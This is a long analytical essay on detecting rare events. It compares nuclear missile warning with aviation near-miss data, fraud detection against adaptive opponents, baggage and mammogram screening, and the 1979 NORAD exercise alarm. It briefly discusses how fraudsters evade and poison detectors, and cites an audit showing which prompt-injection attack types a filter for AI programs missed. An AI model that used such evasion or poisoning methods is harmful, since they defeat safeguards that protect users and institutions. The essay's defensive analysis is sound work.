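The Norwegian rocket was a real launch, so a launch detector should have reported it. Judging whether it was an attack depended partly on a launch notice that was sitting in a ministry. Access to that notice would have helped a program more than any amount of training. A program trained on earlier research rockets from Andøya might even have raised more concern than the officers did, because this rocket flew higher than the others.

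So a classifier would probably have caught one of the four errors, might have caught another, and would have done little about the other two. That doesn't make hand-written software better, since Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems also perform poorly in novel situations. The systems of 1960 and 1983 both failed in conditions their designers had not allowed for.

The officers also used evidence that no sensor had recorded. A classifier that receives only radar echoes cannot use the fact that Khrushchev was visiting New York. A designer could add the whereabouts of foreign leaders as an input, but with no attacks in the data, the program could not learn how much weight to give it, so a person would have to choose.

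### How aviation collects near misses

Aviation has two main sources of information about near misses: people who report them and machines that record them.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has taken confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, so the reports don't go straight to the body that can punish the people who write them. FAA rules also bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. Specialists read each report and alert the people responsible to any urgent hazard. They then combine reports of the same event, remove names, and label the reports so that others can search them. Separate programmes collect reports from airline and air traffic control staff, and controllers must report some events, such as when they suspect that aircraft flew closer together than allowed.

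Because people miss things and may prefer not to report their own mistakes, airlines also analyse data from their aircraft's recorders. Software searches ordinary flights for signs of trouble, such as a TCAS command to climb or descend. Many airlines send their data to a shared FAA programme, where the non-profit MITRE removes identifying details and combines the data. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, and holds recorder data from over 32 million flights.

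Pooling data this way makes rare patterns easier to find. If a problem occurs once in a million flights, a small airline with 50,000 flights a year would expect to see it once in twenty years. A pool of ten million annual flights would have about ten cases each year.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land at Reagan National Airport near Washington. All 67 people on board died. According to NTSB figures, there had already been many near misses there.

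| Source of data near the airport | Period | Encounters between helicopters and airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85, among 16,116 reports |
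| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90, among 172,518 reports |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

Not all of the 15,214 encounters were dangerous. Pilots at Reagan often kept their distance from other aircraft by sight, with a controller's permission, and the radar data does not show when they did. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted, and that the FAA had no standard definition of the term. Before the collision, nobody routinely totaled the radar encounters.

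An automated FAA system flagged 874 risky encounters for review around Reagan National Airport (DCA) between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, rather than how close the aircraft had come to colliding, so they could overlook a dangerous but permitted practice however often it appeared in the data.

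The most familiar measure of collision risk was misleading at Reagan. Airliners near the airport received 13.9 TCAS commands per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7 and the 114th highest rate among 257 airports. But TCAS stops issuing commands to a descending airplane at 900 feet, and airplanes landing at Reagan passed closest to the helicopters after descending below that height. About half of the airliners using the airport also did not record the simpler traffic warnings for their safety programmes.

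The Army's data had a larger gap because the Army did not analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety, and its pilots filed no near-miss reports for the area. A helicopter crew could also be in a near miss without knowing it, because a helicopter without TCAS receives no alert when an airliner does. One civilian helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering TCAS commands in airliners.

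Even without these totals, controllers at the airport had identified a hotspot where the aircraft later collided. They proposed changes to the helicopter routes, but FAA managers resisted. The NTSB included the position of the helicopter route, the failure to review routes and available data, and the failure to act on recommendations in the probable cause. Better analysis could have strengthened the controllers' case, but someone would still have had to accept it and change the route.

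### Do near misses share causes with accidents?

Learning from near misses assumes that they have the same causes as accidents. Herbert Heinrich, who worked on safety for an American insurance company, made an influential version of this claim in 1931. He estimated that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury, which led many safety managers to expect that preventing minor accidents would also reduce serious injuries.

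Whether reducing near misses also prevents accidents depends on which near misses are reduced. Suppose one cause produces 1,000 near misses a year, each with a one in a million chance of becoming an accident, and a second cause produces one near miss a year, with a 1 in 100 chance. The first cause then leads to 0.001 accidents a year and the second to 0.01. Halving the near misses from the first cause would remove about half of all near misses but less than 5% of accidents, so safety would improve much less than the drop in near misses suggested.

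The Washington collision supports the assumption. Over half of the earlier TCAS commands triggered by helicopters may have involved a helicopter above its permitted altitude, and two-thirds occurred at night. The collision happened at night, at about 278 feet, on a helicopter route with a 200-foot limit. Earlier reports had also mentioned the same runway, poor radio communication, and a single controller handling both helicopters and airplanes. But this evidence is partly a product of hindsight. The NTSB's map showed close encounters clustered in several places, and the map alone did not show which of them would have an accident.

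Uber's earlier incidents, by contrast, seem to have given little warning of its fatal crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that its test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car hit a bollard in a bicycle lane, and in another an operator had to take over to avoid a head-on crash. Counting these incidents would have shown that the cars were immature, but their descriptions do not suggest that the software might kill a pedestrian because it kept changing how it classified her. Searching ordinary drives for objects that the software reclassified several times would have been more useful, even where no incident followed.

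Near-miss records are also biased. A TCAS command leaves a record because the protection worked, but the aircraft left no such record below 900 feet, where that protection was absent. Near-miss data can therefore be most plentiful for dangers that existing defences already handle and sparse for those that will get past them.

### What false warnings leave out

A false warning of attack is a near miss for one kind of accident, retaliation against an attack that never happened. The four cases show how sensors, chips and messages can go wrong and what kinds of evidence helped officers discover the errors. Someone stopped the error each time, so the cases include no example of what leaders do when a false warning convinces everyone below them.

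We can learn almost nothing about missed attacks from false warnings. The relevant near miss would be a real attack that a system almost failed to report. The closest thing in the records is a test launch that one sensor detected and another missed, which is useful only for learning about launch detection.

Fixes for false warnings could make missed attacks more likely. If Soviet engineers had responded to the 1983 false alarm by making the satellites ignore every bright flash above sunlit cloud, they would have prevented that error from recurring, but the satellites might also have ignored a missile rising through the same cloud. Road and air accidents have involved similar mistakes. Uber suppressed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The designers of TCAS set the 900-foot limit partly to prevent unnecessary commands near the ground. The newer ACAS X has the same limit,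 but when investigators simulated the Washington encounter with commands allowed down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%, according to Homendy. If engineers made a missile warning system less sensitive, peacetime records would show the fall in false warnings but not any rise in missed attacks.

States also don't share their false warnings the way airlines share their near misses. The Soviet error of 1983 became public only in the 1990s, so until then other countries' engineers could not use it to check their own satellites. Governments have a reason for secrecy that airlines lack, because explaining how sunlight caused a satellite's false alarm may help an adversary work out what the satellite cannot detect. Some organisations stay quiet out of embarrassment alone. Fortune reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting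 the pedestrian, and left out that the car had then dragged her.

Some sharing is possible despite these obstacles. Airlines compete with each other but share data through a programme with strict rules. Even the NTSB needs approval from the programme's board to obtain data, and cannot publish the data without a review. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing launch data, but it never opened. The bill now before the US Senate would create a record of military AI failures and near misses, but only within the Pentagon.

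A wider exchange could begin with causes that reveal little about any particular sensor, such as the Moon, a research rocket or a training tape. It would probably still contain few cases. Radar recorded about 390 close encounters a month around one airport, while publicly known false warnings that reached senior officials number perhaps a dozen or two in more than sixty years. If most of those warnings had different causes, as the four American conferences did, the estimate based on causes seen only once implies that the next serious false warning will probably have a cause not on the list.

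## Opponents who adapt to the detector

The rising Moon, the faulty chip and the research rocket caused false warnings by accident. A government planning a nuclear attack could study the warning system, then choose the time and form of attack that the system was least likely to detect. Of the four civilian fields, only fraud detection regularly faces opponents who do this. But fraudsters attack many times for small sums, and companies learn from the losses. Fraud detection methods may therefore not work against an opponent who attacks once.

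### Chance and choice

Diseases, weather and traffic change over time, but nobody changes them to defeat a detector. Evolution can still make a disease harder to detect. In 2006 Swedish laboratories discovered a strain of chlamydia that lacked the stretch of DNA that two widely used tests targeted. It had become common in counties that relied on those tests, because people infected with it tested negative and went untreated. A human opponent can adapt to a detector deliberately and much faster.

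*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) explains why attackers who adapt undermine the usual way of estimating risk. Analysts often multiply together the probability of an attack, the probability that it would succeed, and the harm it would do. A similar calculation works for tornadoes, but an attacker can react to the estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to succeed. The third attack then becomes the most likely, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker learned it.

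Secrecy would prevent that, but the attacker can also do research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker chooses between two targets, such as ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which would save 900,000 of those lives there, or both ports lightly, which would save 800,000 at either.

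If the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on Port B would work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it would fail and try Port A instead. This weakens the case for protecting B heavily, even though B looks like the obvious target.

| Defence | Expected number of lives saved |
|---|---|
| Port B heavily | 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 |
| Both ports lightly | 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 |

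The defender should protect both ports, even though the experts' original probabilities were correct.

A US government model of bioterrorism made the kind of mistake Brown and Cox describe. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) found that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much harm each attack would do. The committee recommended models in which the attacker observes the defences and picks the most damaging option. The defender then has to prepare for the worst attack instead of the average one. Brown co-wrote an appendix to the report, so the two criticisms are not independent, but anyone can check the arithmetic for the ports.

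### How fraudsters and companies respond to each other

Adversarial drift is the change fraudsters make to their methods to beat a detector. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes it, drawing on experience at the travel company Booking.com. When a company blocks a fraud, the fraudster modifies it until it succeeds, then uses that version more often. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old tricks to see whether the company still catches them. Honest customers' behaviour changes too, for example when the company redesigns its website, and a detector that flags everything unusual will then raise a burst of false alarms.

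Fraudsters can also find a decision threshold by trial and error. In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) describe fraudsters who "poke" around a retailer's system until their orders cluster just below the level at which the retailer would investigate. Their system, which Amazon uses, gives extra weight to newly labelled orders near that level. They report that it has reduced fraud losses, though all three have posts at Amazon.

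Companies repair their detectors in a cycle:

1. A fraud gets through and someone loses money.
2. An investigator or a cardholder reports it, sometimes weeks later.
3. An investigator writes a temporary rule to block similar payments.
4. Engineers retrain the program on the new labels and can then remove the rule.
5. Fraudsters look for another method.

Large companies have enough computing power to retrain their models every day. To get labels for payments they would otherwise block, they can also approve a small random share of all payments, however suspicious, and accept the fraud that gets through.

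Repeated attempts help fraudsters as well. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fraudster that learned from whether each payment went through. Against one type of detector, on synthetic data, 15% of its first 300 frauds succeeded, as did 37% of its first 1,000 and 75% of its first 4,000. In that test, it controlled every feature of a payment. When it could not see or control the features based on the history of the card and the shop, its success rate stayed between 24% and 28%. The detector did not retrain during these tests, so they don't show how the fraudster would do against a company that updates its detector in response.

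### Fraud that leaves the data looking normal

While companies wait for labels, they often monitor a detector by checking whether payments overall have changed, for example in amount or location. This check can miss evasion, in which fraudsters make their payments resemble honest ones.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated the problem using a dataset of 590,540 online payments. It left the payments unchanged but relabelled more and more frauds as honest, until the labelled share of fraud had fallen from 3.6% to 0.2%. The monitors gave exactly the same readings as without the relabelling, which was certain in advance because they did not use labels and nothing else had changed. Better monitoring of the same unlabelled data cannot detect such a change.

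Poisoning affects the training data instead. If an opponent can get frauds recorded as honest payments, the next version of the program may learn to approve them. Missile warning has no attack labels to corrupt, but an adversary supplies many of the examples of "no attack". Every exercise and test launch it holds in peacetime can become one in its rivals' data, whether or not it intends this. A program trained on those examples may give a low score to an attack that begins like an exercise.

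### Simulated opponents that obey real constraints

Engineers can test a detector against simulated opponents before real ones find its weaknesses. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *FraudBench* that the results depend heavily on the constraints placed on the simulated opponent. In their loan data, for example, the monthly instalment must match the loan's size, interest rate and length. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332, and a lender could reject a record with any other figure. Borrowers also cannot edit a credit bureau's records, though they can misstate their income.

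The researchers ran the same attack on a neural network, applying these constraints in three ways. The table shows how many valid records changed the program's answer, averaged over three runs.

| How the test applied the constraints | Loan data | Online payment data |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them during the attack, then discarded invalid records | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repaired records during the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
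| Also limited changes to what a real attacker could control | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

Discarding invalid records after the attack made the loan detector look almost invulnerable, because hardly any of the records the attack produced were valid. Once the attack followed the instalment formula, it succeeded on about 2,000 of roughly 26,800 test records. Limiting what the attacker could change raised that number to about 2,830. The attack changed the detector's answer for about 2,830 records with or without the limits, but only 73% of those records were valid without the limits, and all of them were valid with the limits.

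In the payment data, the same kind of limit removed nearly all the successful attacks, because the detector relied mostly on information that the attacker could not change. The limits also affected which detector looked best. In a second type of attack on the same data, the neural network ranked first of three when the researchers counted every record, but last when they counted only valid ones.

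On the loan data, training on simulated attacks raised the area under the precision–recall curve during an attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about the same as the original program achieved with no attack. But the test used the same type of attack as the training, so a different type might be more effective. The study also did not measure the resources an attacker would need, and its loan data records defaults, not fraud.

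A simulated missile attacker would need realistic physical limits from the start. If it could launch a rocket without producing heat, it would defeat any infrared detector, and discarding those impossible launches afterwards would show little about what a real attacker could do. The payment results also suggest that a detector is harder to evade if it relies on things an attacker cannot change, such as the energy needed to lift a warhead.

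Even a realistic simulation may give the wrong detection rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compared how well detectors caught deliberate disturbances in a simulated industrial process and a real plant. Detection rates from the simulation did not hold at the plant, where neural networks did worst, but detectors that did relatively well in one setting tended to do relatively well in the other. The study covered only two processes, both running steadily, but it suggests that a simulator could help engineers choose a detector even if it cannot show how many attacks that detector would miss.

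### Average recall and the opponent's choice

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the attack types that make up 98% of its tests, but only 20% of the rest. Its average recall is:

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 97.4%

The detector's recall is only 20% against an opponent who knows which types of attack it detects poorly and can use them. The table shows two ways to improve the detector.

| Change | Average recall | Recall against an informed opponent |
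|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 20% |
| Raise the common types from 99% to 99.9% | 98.3% | 20% |
| Raise the weak types from 20% to 60% | 98.2% | 60% |

A buyer comparing averages would choose the first improvement, which does nothing to stop an informed opponent.

Real tests can be just as uneven. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a filter for malicious instructions hidden in text that AI programs read. Two of the 31 attack types made up 3,393 of the 3,479 malicious test cases. The filter's measured recall was 94.77%, yet it missed seven other types entirely, each of which had only one test case. One case is too few to establish that the filter would always miss that type, but an attacker could find out by trying more.

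The worst figure can be too pessimistic if the opponent does not know which types the detector is weak on. In the example above, recall would be 59.5% against an opponent with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Since defenders seldom know how much an opponent has learned, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose largest expected loss across the whole range of possibilities is smallest.

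An opponent can also choose when to attack. A detector that misses 1% of attacks on ordinary days but 50% on one day in a thousand would miss about 1.05% of attacks on randomly chosen days. An attacker who could recognise the bad days would wait less than three years for one, on average, and would then have an even chance of going undetected. In a crisis, though, the attacker may not be able to wait that long.

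### A bank that meets one fraudster

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to Zeng and colleagues, but a single fraud rarely matters much to a large bank, which can spread losses over many customers or insure against some of the losses. Companies can also put a price on both missed frauds and false alarms. Butler and colleagues calculate the threshold for investigating an order from its value, the profit margin, the cost of an investigation and the cost of annoying an honest customer.

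Suppose the margin is 10%, an investigation costs $5 and annoying an honest customer costs $20. Under their formula, the retailer should investigate a $500 order if the chance of fraud is above 14%, but a $50 order only if it is above 43%. If those cost estimates are wrong, the retailer loses some money and adjusts the threshold.

Suppose a bank will face only one fraud attempt, with everything it holds at stake. It has no earlier frauds to train on, and it cannot approve a few suspicious payments to see what happens, because its first loss would ruin it. Its average loss over many attempts is irrelevant because there will be only one. Insurance would be little use if the insurers kept their money in the same bank. Freezing every account by mistake could also ruin the bank, because frightened customers might withdraw their money as soon as it reopened. A fraudster who had bet on the bank's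 collapse would profit whether the fraud or the mistaken freeze caused it.

The repair cycle would be almost useless to this bank. The bank could still pay people to play the fraudster, which is called red teaming. The National Academies committee recommended this for bioterrorism as a fairly cheap way for officials to learn what they had overlooked. But red teaming does not show how to divide a budget among the weaknesses it finds, and a red team may not think of the real attacker's plan. The bank would also want to ensure that no single payment could empty its vault, so that it could survive missing the fraud.

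Missile warning resembles this bank more than a card company, though not exactly. A limited nuclear strike might leave a government able to study what its sensors missed. Nuclear rivals can also learn about each other without an attack, by observing exercises and patrols over decades. But no fund could compensate a country for a nuclear war, and its engineers might never get to retrain the detector.

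### False alarms on purpose

A fraudster nearly always wants to avoid setting off the detector, but a nuclear adversary might want to cause false alarms. *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), by two faculty members at the US National Defense University, warns that operators will hesitate to declare an emergency if they have been "burned by false alarms unknowingly contrived by the enemy". They might then dismiss the warning of a real attack as another error.

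Earlier alarms can affect judgement even when every report is accurate. In spring 1973, Israel went on alert at considerable expense because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, but no attack came. When Egyptian forces gathered again that autumn, Israeli intelligence mostly interpreted the movements as an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Historians disagree about how much the earlier alert contributed to the mistake.

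Engineers may also respond to repeated false alarms by requiring too many sensors to agree, a problem that insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome", according to the War on the Rocks article. An opponent could therefore use false alarms to make a later attack harder to detect.

Deliberate false alarms also undermine calculations that assume false alarms are accidental. In the earlier base-rate example, two sensors with unrelated errors produced a confirmed false alarm about once in 190 years. That figure comes from multiplying the two error rates, which is not valid if an opponent can trigger both sensors at once. Sensors that rely on different physics still help, because the opponent would need a way to trigger each one.

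None of the publicly known false warnings of nuclear attack appears to have been deliberate. A country that faked a missile attack on its rival would risk real retaliation, but a third party that wanted the two countries to fight would have less to fear.

### What limits a nuclear attacker

A fraudster can test a stolen card with a small purchase and learn within seconds whether it worked. A government planning a nuclear attack has no comparable way to test its rival's detector. It may learn something through espionage, but its rivals do not publish which of its test launches they detected. A nuclear attacker might also get only one attempt, and the simulated fraudster that reached a 75% success rate after thousands of attempts succeeded only 15% of the time at first.

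Lack of practice is only partial protection, however. When Lunghi and colleagues used a neural network as the detector on the same synthetic data, at least 62% of the first 300 frauds succeeded, whatever the fraudster could see or control. Security engineers also follow the maxim "no security through obscurity", which means they should assume an opponent will eventually discover how a system works, and a government may not know when that has happened.

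Openness can even help the defender. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who could research both ports would have a 28% chance of finding that neither attack would work, and might then give up. With less information, the attacker would always try one of the attacks.

A large missile attack is also physically hard to hide. A fraudulent payment can match an honest one in every recorded detail, but hundreds of missiles have to burn fuel, and the detector does not have to catch them all. If it had a 20% chance of detecting each of 20 missiles, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But if one cause, such as the loss of a satellite, hid every missile, launching more would not make detection more likely, though the loss itself could be a warning.

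Nor does a detector have to be perfect to deter an attack, because deterrence depends on what the attacker expects. Let G be the attacker's gain from an undetected attack, L the loss from retaliation after a detected one, and r the attacker's estimate of the detector's recall. An attack is worthwhile only if:

(1 − r)G > rL, or r < G / (G + L)

An attacker that would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from success has reason to attack only if it believes recall is below 1%. Even the detector with 20% recall against its weak types would be enough to deter this attacker. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review expressed a similar aim when it said that adversaries "can have no confidence" in a surprise first strike.

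This calculation assumes that the alternative to attacking is peace. A leader who expects to be attacked tomorrow may accept much worse odds. The calculation also assumes that retaliation depends on detecting the attack in time. If a country's submarines would retaliate anyway, better warning adds less to deterrence. A false alarm from a detector good enough to deter an attack could still start a war.

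## People who watch for events that almost never come

Before a warning reaches a president, a crew has to judge whether it is valid. A crew member can spend a whole career in that job without seeing a real attack. Psychologists have studied several ways such work goes wrong. After many false alarms, people respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which is called alarm fatigue. People searching for something also miss it more often when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Automation bias, the habit Scharre worried about, is accepting a machine's output without checking it against other evidence.

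Reducing one of these effects can increase another. A detector with fewer false alarms causes less alarm fatigue, but its crew will rarely see it make a mistake, so they may stop checking it.

### Alarm fatigue

In 1995 the psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton reported an experiment in which students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to that share. When a quarter of the alarms were real, for example, they answered about a quarter of them. The rest of the students answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

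Matching is a poor strategy if real and false alarms sound alike. A student who answers a quarter of the alarms will answer only about a quarter of the real ones. Even if the detector has 99% recall, the detector and the student together will have about 25%. But the students had little to lose by ignoring an alarm, so a nurse with a sepsis alert may behave differently.

Missile crews have orders to assess every alarm, so fatigue would more likely lead them to dismiss one too easily than to ignore it. After a false warning in November 1979, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that "there is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me". This was one official's impression, and officers may also stay calm because they are good at recognising false alarms. Every alarm so far has been false, so we can't tell from a record of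 quick dismissals whether officers are complacent or skilled.

### Searching for rare targets

People who do the searching themselves miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, measured it with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In the one-in-a-hundred condition, 12 people each searched 2,000 images, so each had only about 20 targets to find.

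Some of these misses may come from answering too quickly. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who seldom see a target start to respond faster, and can often correct a miss if given the chance. But in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers.

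Experts at work miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty showed cancer, but the radiologists read so many other mammograms that cancer made up only about 1% of cases. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed before.

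The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap. But lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could distinguish them from other items about as well as when they were more common, but raised their decision threshold, so they needed more evidence before reporting one. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results and that the average shift is an overestimate.

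A higher threshold does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeatedly being told there was nothing to find strengthens the habit of answering "no". Missile crews learn within about half an hour whether an alarm was real, while radiologists seldom get such quick feedback, so crews may raise their thresholds more. This is an extrapolation, because targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases in most of the low-prevalence tests.

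Detection also depends on how rare each kind of target is. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

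### Artificial weapons in real bags

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which adds artificial weapons to the X-ray images that screeners see. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe how it works:

1. The system inserts an image of a gun, a bomb or another threat into the live X-ray view of a passenger's bag.
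2. The screener examines the bag as usual and either reports a threat or lets the bag pass.
3. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. If not, the system records a miss.
4. Supervisors check each screener's monthly score and send anyone below the required standard for retraining.

This gives supervisors ground truth that real bags cannot provide, because nobody knows how many real weapons pass unnoticed. It may also improve detection by making weapons seem more common. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested screeners on five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many threats. The screeners did better on that set and stayed better on the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. *Individual differences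 predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier series of experiments, such a burst of frequent targets was the only one of seven remedies that raised detection, though it also raised false alarms.

Becker and colleagues scattered single test targets through a search, which is closer to what airports do. Students looked for two rare targets, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. When all the test targets were Ts, the students got better at finding real Ts but no better at finding Os. In another version, which tracked eye movements, the tests redirected students' attention without making their search more thorough. With or without the tests, students inspected about 17 of the 24 items in displays with no target, but the tests led them to look first at items that resembled the more common test target.

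If screeners respond in the same way, a library full of gun images will mainly help them find guns. The score measures recall only for the inserted images, and recall for a home-made bomb unlike any of them could be much lower. A monthly score may also be based on only a few images. A screener who catches 18 of 20 scores 90%, but their true recall for such images could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

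Inserted images also test only one part of a checkpoint. In 2015 American investigators reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body scanners and hand searches as well as baggage screening, so the 95% failure rate is not a miss rate for baggage screeners, though people sometimes quote it as one.

Having a second person look may work just as well as inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting them did not improve recall beyond what two readers achieved.

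### The attack that came from an exercise

A warning centre could insert artificial missiles into its crews' displays in the same way. An accident at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, shows why that would be dangerous.

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The attack looked convincing because it was an exercise designed to be realistic. Officers held a threat assessment conference. Ten interceptors took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him.

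Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a missile. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to an American diplomatic account from the time cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The interceptors, which carried no nuclear weapons, returned to base.

Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. According to the diplomatic account, no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status, but the National Security Archive describes alert actions by bomber and missile forces. American diplomats had a reason to play the incident down, because the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about it within days. Early reports blamed the incident on a technician who loaded the wrong tape, while later official accounts described a software test whose simulated data had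 reached the live computers.

A test of officers' vigilance would need data as realistic as NORAD's was that morning, though NORAD was not trying to test vigilance then. If officers can see that an attack is artificial, their response will not show whether they would notice and believe a real one. But if data that realistic escapes the test, real forces may respond to it.

Airports can accept this risk because a mistaken response to an artificial gun causes little more than a delay. Evans and colleagues also had a safeguard, under which radiologists learned that a case was a test when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. A warning centre could similarly stop a report of an artificial attack as the crew tried to send it. But the block would have to work almost every time and never stop a report of a real attack.

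The table assumes that the block fails once in every 100,000 tests. It shows how often a false attack would escape, and how much a year of testing could reveal about the crews if they missed nothing. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Tests per year | Average time between escapes | Upper limit on the crews' miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8,300 years | 25% |
| 365 | 270 years | 0.8% |
| 3,650 | 27 years | 0.08% |

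Ten tests a day would be enough to measure vigilance well, but false attacks would escape about seven times as often as the two independent sensors in the earlier example gave false alarms. If tests were monthly, false attacks would rarely escape, but the tests would provide little information about vigilance.

Tests would also change what an alarm means to the crew. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, then even with monthly tests, an attack on the screen would be 12,000 times as likely to be a test as to be real. Crews might report every alarm promptly, as airport screeners do, without believing that any of them was real.

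### Training away from the live system

After 1979 the US military built a facility for testing warning software away from the live computers. Crews can also train on separate systems. A simulator with no connection to the live network cannot send simulated attacks to it.

But a crew in a simulator knows that no real missiles are coming, and expects to see an attack before the session ends. Its results may therefore overstate how well it would do on duty, just as the radiologists missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory but 30% at work. A simulator can test whether officers recognise an attack when they expect one and follow the right procedure, but not whether they would notice the first sign of one at the end of an uneventful night. It also leaves out faults in the live equipment, such as the chip failure in 1980.

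Better labelling could make some live tests safer. Eurasia Review recommends that exercise data keep a label showing its origin whenever it is summarised or transferred, and that exercise software have temporary permissions that cannot authorise real operations. It also suggests deliberately removing a label to check that the live system still blocks the data. Software could read the label but hide it from the crew, so the test would still look real. A centre could then insert a single artificial hot spot into one analyst's view, and simulate full attacks only on the separate system.

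### Accepting the machine's answer

Machine learning is another way to avoid the low-prevalence effect, because a program's threshold does not rise after a quiet year unless engineers change it. But the crew then has to judge the program's output instead of searching for missiles.

Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how well radiologists do this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

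| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when they got bad advice. The size of the effect may be different in clinics, because no patient depended on the ratings and real systems make far fewer errors. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, so automation bias does not always outweigh the benefits of good advice.

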